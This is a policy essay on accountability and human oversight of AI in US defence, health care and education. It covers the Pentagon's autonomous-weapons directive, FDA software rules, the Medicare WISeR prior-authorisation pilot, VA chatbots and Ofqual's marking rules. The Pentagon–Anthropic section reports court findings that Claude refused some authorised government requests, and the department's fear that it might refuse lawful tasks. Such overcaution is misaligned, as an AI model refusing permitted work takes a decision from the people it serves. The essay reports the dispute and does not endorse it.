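The reviewers answer for approving the drone for service, and they should have asked whether it could tell a launcher from a truck under realistic conditions. The military service that built it must also certify the operators' training and design controls that operators can understand. These people all have different information, since the operator who sees the farm may never have read the test results, and the reviewers who know those results never see the farm.

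The directive assigns these duties but does not specify how to divide the blame for a failure when everyone has done roughly what they should. Its best protection is the monitoring it requires after a weapon enters service, because the drone may work well for a year and then fail when it encounters a new kind of truck.

A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones shows how incentives can weaken a reviewer's position. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Approvers can also issue interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk. If refusing takes more effort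 than approving, a hesitant reviewer has a reason to approve. Still, making refusals traceable is sensible, and delay can also harm soldiers under drone attack. The department issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

A planned Autonomous Warfare Command may also put more of the responsibilities in one place. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and wants it to have "service-like authorities". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule under which it would begin operating by October 2027. At present the services mostly design weapons and train operators, while combatant commanders use the weapons. A command that did both would have less reason to report that its own weapon was unsuitable.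 Senior approvals would still be made outside the command, unless a revised directive moved them.

### What remains of the 2024 memorandum

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Department of Defense. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it does not cover the CIA, police or border agencies. In October 2024, President Biden tried to govern AI across the security agencies with National Security Memorandum 25. The accompanying framework banned certain uses, such as removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it required agencies to assess risks, train operators and provide human oversight.

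President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, since Biden's memorandum had ordered it. Agencies may have kept some of its practices in their own rules, but NSPM-11 requires them to align those rules with the new policy.

The new memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it. This is close to the usual meaning of human oversight, but it doesn't require a person to do the monitoring. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses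 the civil liberties language as lip service. That may prove right, though much depends on the detailed rules.

NSPM-11 ordered two sets of rules within 90 days, by 3 September. One was a policy for AI in national security systems, consistent with OMB's general rules "to the extent appropriate". The other was an update to Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews afterwards. Neither appears to be public, so the 2023 directive is the latest text the public can read. Some protection for nuclear decisions also remains in law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

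Military doctrine has moved faster. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting manual without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a chapter on an expected move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then be on the loop rather than in it. A Pentagon official insisted that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be accurate as a description of current practice, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require it.

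### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most public argument over these limits has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

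The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* describes this label as more commonly used for foreign adversaries. Defence contractors now have to certify that they don't use Claude in their military work.

Anthropic argued that today's best models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. It held that a developer could make limits on these uses a condition of supply. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command set the limits, and that a commander can't depend on software that might refuse a lawful order. That concern had some basis in experience, since the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material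 about violence, according to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative news site PJ Media.

Two courts have reached different results because the department used two statutes. The first concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the designation made under that statute. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that she found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. The second statute is broader and covers any person able to disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one.

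Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" more broadly than Congress intended.

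The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies can still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Neither court decided who should set the limits on autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 decided this as policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system the forces depend on. I think the Pentagon has the better argument about who should have the final say, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. That doesn't mean the government's limits are adequate. Anthropic's restriction was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits fully autonomous weapons once the right officials have signed off, and the department makes the first judgment about what is lawful. If Anthropic's restriction was wise, the government could adopt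 it as its own rule.

### Talks at the United Nations

International law might set a limit independent of suppliers and national defence ministries. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft by consensus the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts called for human judgment and control suited to the context, which is almost as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's wording.

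The UN secretary-general wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but states have not concluded one. Because the review conference works by consensus, one government can hold up agreement on the draft. The General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks. In late 2025, the US joined Russia in voting against a follow-up resolution. The Assembly can't bind states, so a treaty that most of them support might still leave out the countries with the most advanced weapons.

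### Who can look in from outside

Without a treaty, other bodies have to oversee security agencies. Each large US department has an inspector general, who audits it and investigates misconduct. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Pentagon's. Their offices still publish reports. But the law allows the defense secretary to halt an inspector general's inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence to protect national security, provided Congress is told.

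Congress has broader powers because its committees control budgets, can demand evidence and can receive classified briefings. An individual member has far less power. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter that Senator Ruben Gallego sent to Hegseth in June 2026, asking how the department would prevent accidental harm while it rushed to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Gallego set a two-week deadline but couldn't compel an answer.

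Congress also has its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In October 2026, the GAO published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI. However, four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with those principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The division that helps staff apply the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

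Ten projects is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles aren't binding. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because Directive 3000.09 relies on monitoring to catch problems such as those that arise when a drone encounters a new kind of truck, and the people building some of these systems couldn't say whether they would be monitored.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effects on ordinary people. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed three members. Until it regains one, the board can't start formal inquiries, although its staff can finish some existing work.

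In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a stronger position. Senior judges in the commissioner's office must approve most warrants for interception, hacking and bulk data before they take effect, and its inspectors check afterwards how agencies used them. The office is still operating, and it can stop an activity before it starts, which the American bodies mostly can't. However, its authority depends on which surveillance power an agency uses, not on whether AI is involved. The commissioner can more easily examine how an agency obtained the data for a model than whether an analyst trusted the model's output too much. Decisions about military targets are largely outside the commissioner's remit.

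### Does secrecy leave only internal oversight?

Defence officials can make a serious argument for keeping oversight internal. To judge an autonomous weapon, a reviewer must know how it recognises targets and what makes it fail. An enemy who knew this could fool the weapon with decoys or false signals, both of which the directive includes in its definition of failure. But with oversight kept internal, the public would be unable to question the only people who can check the weapon properly.

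Critics reply that nobody can verify oversight of that kind, and the first decade of Directive 3000.09 supports them. The Pentagon could truthfully describe a demanding approval process even though no weapon had ever gone through it, and outsiders found this out because an official chose to confirm it.

Secrecy is a reason to require security clearance for overseers, but I don't think it shows that they must work for the people they oversee. The UK's judges and the US congressional committees see secret material, and GAO described problems in ten military projects without publishing the design of any weapon. The Pentagon also withholds some material that isn't classified. NDTV reports that the department hasn't released its new, unclassified targeting manual, although it published earlier editions.

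Independent overseers with clearance solve only part of the problem, because the public still has to trust them, as it must trust the monitoring authority that examined DWP's fraud model. The Pentagon could reduce how much the public has to take on trust by publishing how many weapons it reviewed, refused and exempted by waiver each year. Readers might infer a secret programme from a very small number, in which case the Pentagon could publish the total a few years late. The public would then know whether any reviews had taken place, though not whether they were any good.

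### Visas and air passengers

Security rules affect ordinary case decisions most directly at the border. A consular officer deciding on a visa works much like a benefits caseworker, going through a queue of files, perhaps with a warning from a database or a model. Biden's framework barred AI from making the final decision on a person's immigration status, but NSPM-11 contains no such ban. US law still makes the consular officer responsible for granting or refusing the visa, so a person still makes the decision, at least formally.

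If the officer refuses a visa on security grounds, the applicant has little recourse, because the officer doesn't have to give reasons and American courts rarely review the decision. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), an American woman challenged the refusal of a visa to her Salvadoran husband. Officials first cited only a broad legal provision, and disclosed only in response to a lawsuit that they suspected him of belonging to a gang. The Supreme Court ruled against her. The case didn't involve AI, but if the suspicion had come from an AI model, the couple would have had no better chance of learning about it or correcting it.

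In the EU, police units compare airlines' booking data with databases and preset criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that an official must check each match individually before the authorities act on it, and that the units may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria without human intervention. The Court cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when individual checks found that at least five in every six people flagged by the computer had been flagged wrongly.

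## Who answers for AI in health care

In health care, the law often reserves the final decision for a licensed clinician. By then, AI may have suggested a diagnosis, or sorted treatment requests into those to approve and those that need a second look. A doctor making a diagnosis can usually question the patient in person, but a clinician reviewing a claim for an insurer has only a file. In one American programme, the reviewing clinician works for a company that can earn money when the insurer doesn't pay.

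### When software counts as a medical device

Suppose a program reads the records of a patient with chest pain and recommends a test for heart disease. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the program only if it is a medical device. Congress took some decision-support software out of that category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

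- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", in the wording that Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reproduces, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

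AI that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, even if it clearly shows the basis for its findings. The chest pain program might pass all four if it shows the doctor the test results and guideline behind its recommendation.

The fourth criterion is a test of human oversight, but it concerns only what the software is intended to make possible. The software still qualifies even if a doctor with a full waiting room accepts every recommendation without reading the explanation.

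### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in guidance. Critics of the strict 2022 version, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that it added conditions Congress hadn't written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced that version on 6 January 2026. The commissioner promoted the change as a way to encourage innovation in AI, although the new guidance doesn't specifically mention AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger also found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

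The main change is that the FDA now won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. In 2022, the FDA expected software to give several options. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) treats software that gives a single recommendation as possibly not a device at all. According to National Law Review, such software would still fail the third criterion, and the FDA has only chosen not to act. The FDA's own term, "enforcement discretion," suggests the second reading is right. If it is, a future commissioner could reverse the policy without a change in the law.

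The new guidance also loosens the rules for risk scores. A program that predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can be exempt, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. It becomes a regulated device if its maker adds unvalidated data or makes it predict an imminent event. Without FDA review, the chest pain program could therefore estimate the patient's risk over the next ten years but probably couldn't warn of an imminent heart attack.

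A sensible argument for allowing single recommendations is that when only one treatment is appropriate, listing two worse ones wastes the doctor's time. But a list gives the doctor something to compare, while a single answer mostly encourages agreement. The manufacturer also makes the first judgment about whether only one treatment is appropriate.

### The same program in the EU

The EU would probably treat the chest pain program as a medical device. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess devices in those classes before sale, even if a doctor can check the software's reasoning.

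The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent assessment. From August 2028, the manufacturer will have the provider's duties under Article 14 and the hospital will have the deployer's duties under Article 26. These duties may change before then, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

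A doctor's ability to check the software can therefore free its maker from device regulation in the US, but it doesn't take the software out of the high-risk category in the EU. A hospital in Ohio may get the software sooner and more cheaply, while one in Lyon gets software that an independent party has examined. Neither system requires the hospital to show how often its doctors disagree with the software.

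### The duty to look for discrimination

A 2024 US federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bars hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The rule applies whether or not the FDA regulates the tool, and it covers AI as well as simpler tools such as paper flowcharts.

These organisations must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Older formulas for kidney function, for example, adjusted the result for Black patients in a way that made their kidneys look healthier, which could delay a transplant.

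The duty to search covers only tools that use inputs such as race. A model that leaves out race might still underestimate Black patients' needs because it relies on how much their past care cost. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital might never look for the problem.

The duties to search for and mitigate discrimination took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's protections for gender identity but left these duties in place, and they still appear to be in force. The health department's civil rights office enforces them, often after a complaint, but few patients know enough about a hospital's software to complain.

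### Who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis

The table compares the main responsibilities for the chest pain program if it is exempt in the US and high-risk in the EU.

| Who | Exempt software in the US | High-risk device in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must keep the software within the four criteria, but needs no FDA review before sale | Must pass an independent assessment, monitor the product after sale and, once the AI Act's duties apply, design it for oversight |
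| Hospital | Chooses the software and looks for discrimination | Must follow the instructions and, once the duties apply, assign trained overseers |
| Clinician | Checks the basis of the recommendation and makes the diagnosis | Checks the output, can disregard it and makes the diagnosis |

If the program misses the patient's heart disease and the doctor agrees with it, the patient can sue the doctor in either place. An American court would generally ask whether a reasonably competent doctor would have made the same mistake, and following the software's recommendation isn't a complete defense. The patient might also sue the manufacturer, which could reply that it designed the program for a doctor to check its results.

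The US exemption therefore relies heavily on the clinician. The hospital decides how long appointments last and whether anyone trains the doctor to use the program, but neither is part of the FDA test.

### Refusals by private Medicare plans

The other decision, made after the diagnosis, is whether an insurer will pay for treatment. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. About half of its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover them. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning the doctor must get approval before treating the patient.

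Federal rules require a Medicare Advantage plan to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, including their medical history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in 2024 that plans may use an algorithm to assist but can't let it override those facts. If an algorithm predicts that a patient recovering from a fall will need 14 days in a nursing home, the plan can't stop paying on day 15 just because similar patients had gone home by then.

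Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the request. The rule doesn't set a minimum time for the review. In late 2024, CMS proposed additional safeguards for AI but left them out of its April 2025 final rule.

That final rule did bar plans from reopening an approved hospital admission because of clinical information they obtained later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicare Advantage Rule Limits Reversal of Approved Hospital Stays*. Plans can still reopen an approval for fraud or an obvious error.

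Some advocacy groups claim that AI alone has made prior-authorisation decisions in Medicare Advantage, while some insurers maintain that it helps clinicians and reduces paperwork, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. A signature on a refusal doesn't show whether AI made the decision alone or helped a clinician make it.

A patient has 65 days from the date on the refusal notice to ask the plan to reconsider. If the plan upholds its refusal on medical grounds, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Insurers reported about 53 million prior-authorisation decisions to CMS for 2024, including roughly 4 million full or partial refusals. Patients and doctors appealed a little over one refusal in ten, and plans wholly or partly reversed about four in five of those.

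These figures combine refusals that software influenced with refusals it didn't, so they can't show whether AI makes mistakes more likely. A reversal doesn't always mean that the original reviewer was careless, since the doctor may have later sent in a missing test result. The people who appeal also probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so we can't assume that four in five of all refusals were mistaken. But plans reverse enough appealed refusals to suggest that many patients who don't appeal would have won.

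### California's SB 1120

California goes further than the federal rules by directly restricting the AI. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. An insurer that uses AI in these reviews must ensure that the tool uses the patient's own history and circumstances and doesn't rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the tool.

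The insurer can still use AI to approve requests and to prepare the file for the clinician, who might then agree with whatever the AI's summary suggests. SB 1120 makes it unlawful to leave out the clinician, but it doesn't set a minimum time the clinician must spend on a case.

Federal law blocks most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans and of employers that insure their own workers. Californians in Medicare Advantage therefore have to rely on the federal rules, while those in state-regulated plans may be protected by SB 1120. Other states have also been passing laws on AI in insurers' decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*.

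### How a WISeR request is decided

Original Medicare, the part the government runs itself, has rarely asked doctors for prior authorisation. That changed for some treatments on 1 January 2026, when CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot is due to last six years and began with 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

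CMS had good reason to look more closely at some of these services. KFF, a health policy research group, found that Medicare's average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent nationally on WISeR services in 2024.

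A different company reviews requests in each state, using its own algorithm. CMS and Humata Health, which covers Oklahoma, declined to disclose how Humata's works, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*. The process, which CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out, goes like this:

1. The doctor sends a request and supporting records to the company, either directly or through Medicare's regular claims contractor. A doctor can skip this step, but the company then reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays.
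2. The company checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS wants as many automatic approvals as possible. A decision should take no more than three days, or two if delay could seriously endanger the patient.
3. If the company proposes to refuse, a licensed clinician with relevant expertise must review the request and make that recommendation. The company is responsible for supplying the clinical expertise.
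4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary, and can ask to discuss it with another clinician.
5. A formal appeal becomes available only if the patient has the treatment anyway and Medicare refuses the resulting claim, as DLA Piper (2026) explains.

The last step is a serious weakness because a patient whose back injection the company has refused can appeal only after receiving a notice that Medicare may not pay and then having the injection. A patient who can't risk the bill can't formally appeal, although the doctor can keep resubmitting the request. Medicare Advantage members can appeal before treatment.

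The clinician's review is also less independent than it may look. Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care, according to the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Even if that is true, clinicians may know that they see only the files the software did not approve. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that a busy clinician will resist that signal.

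### Who earns money from a refusal

CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings associated with their reviews. EFF, a digital rights group that is suing CMS for records about the model, puts the maximum at 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

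CMS has tried to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. It plans to audit decisions, reduce payments to companies whose decisions are inaccurate, and remove the worst companies from the programme. A company must cover the cost of every resubmission, is paid at most once per patient no matter how often the doctor resubmits, and loses its payment if an appeal succeeds.

These safeguards may be too weak. Low quality scores reduce a company's payment by only 5–10%, according to CMS documents that EFF obtained. The loss of payment after an appeal works only if someone appeals, and that requires the patient to have gone ahead with the treatment without knowing who would pay. If the patient gives up, Medicare saves money and the company can take its share of the savings, whether or not the treatment was necessary.

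Medicare has had a similar problem before. According to DLA Piper, auditors whose fees depended on the savings they found caused denials that led to a large backlog of appeals. Doctors in ordinary Medicare earn more when they do more, as CMS could point out, but that doesn't mean the reviewer needs a financial interest too. I think CMS should pay these companies for each review, which would make it easier to trust the clinician who signs a refusal.

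### The first results from WISeR

Records EFF published show that CMS noticed problems quickly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter in Arizona hadn't sent any decision letters. CMS asked Virtix Health in Washington about blank letters and questionable patterns of denials. It threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer in Ohio, which had missed even an extended deadline for its online portal.

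Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the technical faults hadn't affected clinical review. Before the launch, Innovaccer had told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was, according to EFF. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that in June, CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its deadlines.

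Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. CMS picked these services because it suspected overuse, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the decisions were bad. To check them, an independent reviewer would have to decide a sample of the refused requests again without seeing the company's answers. CMS has promised audits of accuracy, but the results do not appear to be public. EFF also asked for any tests of the software for accuracy or bias, and in September it still described the AI systems as largely unknown.

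The best evidence on the programme's effect comes from a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal JAMA. They compared changes after the launch in the six states with changes elsewhere. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that from January to June 2026, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash cautioned that the study can't show whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. Some of those patients may have avoided a pointless procedure, while others were probably still waiting.

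Waiting was common. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, which Hanson cites, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who has had regular spinal injections for several years. He made a five-hour round trip to his clinic, learned that he now needed approval, and had to return about a month later for the injection. These accounts show that the new process can burden even patients who eventually get treatment, but they don't show how much of the delay AI caused.

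The model's legal basis is also in dispute. In May, GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that CMS should have submitted the model to Congress before it took effect, because its launch notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with CMS's assurance that the existing coverage rules haven't changed. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the government until 11 December 2026 allows WISeR to continue.

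CMS may also expand the programme. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A four-week wait for approval would be far more harmful for these services than it is for most of the current ones.

### Who oversees clinical AI at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) treats patients in its own hospitals, so it chooses the AI, employs the clinicians and runs the patient safety system. It could in principle connect all three, but its inspector general found in 2026 that it had largely failed to do so for the general-purpose chatbots its clinicians use.

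Two small teams coordinated AI for health care at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2025: the National AI Institute, within the health service, and the chief AI officer's team, within the IT office. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the two teams had no formal governance relationship. Local staff could develop or buy AI without formal approval from either team. The department's National Center for Patient Safety, which would have to recognise a pattern of mistakes, had little contact with the two teams.

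VA provides two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. Clinicians can paste in information about a visit and ask for a draft of the medical record. The inspector general examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and classed 79 as clinical, mostly for writing notes or summarising a patient's care. VA couldn't measure how widely clinicians used the chatbots for this, and nobody tested the prompts centrally.

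VA's Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts a note, does much the same job. The department treats the scribe as high-impact AI, a federal category whose required safeguards include testing before use, continuing monitoring, training and additional human oversight. It didn't treat the chatbots as high-impact, so none of those requirements applied, even when a clinician used one to write the same kind of note.

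VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed the individual user's responsibility. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can be wrong. In a study the inspector general cites, 1.5% of the sentences in AI-written clinical notes were hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements. Of those, 44%, or about one sentence in 150 overall, could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The study didn't test VA's chatbots, but it suggests that a busy clinician could easily miss an error in an otherwise accurate note.

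If a clinician misses an AI error, VA may never learn that AI caused it. The patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspector general searched it for mentions of AI and found none. The search could have missed cases, because the reporting form had no category for AI and VA couldn't identify which medical records a chatbot had helped to write.

One VA leader said the federal guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This makes some sense, because a doctor who saw the patient is often the best person to correct the note. But the doctor can't test the chatbot across thousands of patients or find out that colleagues elsewhere keep finding the same mistake. When the inspector general's staff used Copilot to help analyse evidence for the review, they used prompts that colleagues had already evaluated, and they checked its output against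 the original material. VA's clinicians had no comparable system for testing their prompts.

After an early warning from the inspector general in January 2026, the department put a patient safety representative on an AI committee and planned to add AI to the reporting form. It also accepted three recommendations, one of them only in principle: to define permitted clinical uses and who oversees them, to consider giving the chatbots the scribe's safeguards, and to include AI in its patient safety work. It aims to finish all three by April 2027, and clinicians can keep using the chatbots in the meantime.

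Harris (2025), in *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*, told Congress that GAO had found missing or incorrect information in VA's public inventory of AI uses. GAO recommended in December 2023 that VA correct the inventory, but VA had not done so by September 2025. VA officials also told GAO that existing federal policy could hinder the adoption of generative AI.

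## Who answers for AI in schools and examinations

A student's mark can be wrong because somebody misjudged the answer or because the marking method is unfair to a whole group of students. A teacher can correct a misjudgment by rereading the work. To find and fix a flaw in the method, somebody has to see many students' results together and have the power to change the method. Doctors at Veterans Affairs were similarly limited, because they could correct only their own AI-written notes.

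### Education uses on the EU's high-risk list

Annex III of the AI Act lists four uses of AI in education and vocational training:

- Deciding who gets into a school, university or course, or assigning people to one.
- Evaluating what students have learned, including when the result determines what they study next.
- Assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access.
- Watching students during tests for prohibited behaviour.

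The oversight duties for these uses start in December 2027, as they do for benefits. The Act doesn't name an overseer for each use. Which organisation counts as the deployer depends on how a country runs its schools, so the table gives only the likely answers.

| Use | Likely deployer | Likely overseer | What the overseer usually can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | The university or school, or the ministry if it allocates places centrally | Admissions officer | How the system weighs grades and other evidence for all applicants |
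| Evaluation of learning | The school for classwork, the examination board or ministry for public exams | Teacher or examiner | How the system scores essays in general |
| Placement | The school or local education authority | Teacher or head teacher | The cut-off between levels |
| Monitoring of tests | The university or examination board running the test | Invigilator | Which movements the software treats as suspicious |

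The maker of a general-purpose chatbot may never have intended it for grading, and according to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines make intended purpose decisive in whether a system is high-risk. But under Article 25, an organisation that repurposes such a system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A school that told its staff to grade coursework with a chatbot might therefore have to design the oversight as well as carry it out, which few schools could do.

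Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Human oversight doesn't create another exception, so a school can't use a camera system to work out which pupils are bored, even if a teacher checks every result. The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so software that looks for signs of distress in a pupil's essay would probably fall outside it. Exam software that tracks whether a student looks away from the screen is high-risk but lawful, though it would be illegal if it also claimed to detect nervousness.

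### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

In England, a person must decide the marks that count towards a qualification. In September 2023, the exam regulator Ofqual told all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that issue qualifications) that using AI as the sole marker broke its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgment in marking, and that AI could introduce bias and mistakes that nobody could explain. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes the underlying definition of an assessor as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The rule also applies when a school marks work for a qualification.

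Ofqual took a slightly softer position on remote invigilation, telling awarding organisations in December 2023 that AI alone was "unlikely" to comply. It updated its policy paper in July 2026 but said its regulatory approach "remains the same", in a notice that BATOD reproduces for teachers of deaf children in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. RM, which sells exam software, concludes in *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* that AI-only invigilation still appears incompatible with the rules.

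The ban on using AI as the sole marker doesn't specify how much of the work a person has to do. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson sets out several possibilities if AI ever became the main marker. Examiners could mark every answer a second time, mark only a sample, or just monitor the statistics. Marking everything twice would be the strongest check but would remove most of the savings. Williamson calls the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability "a key regulatory question" but doesn't answer it.

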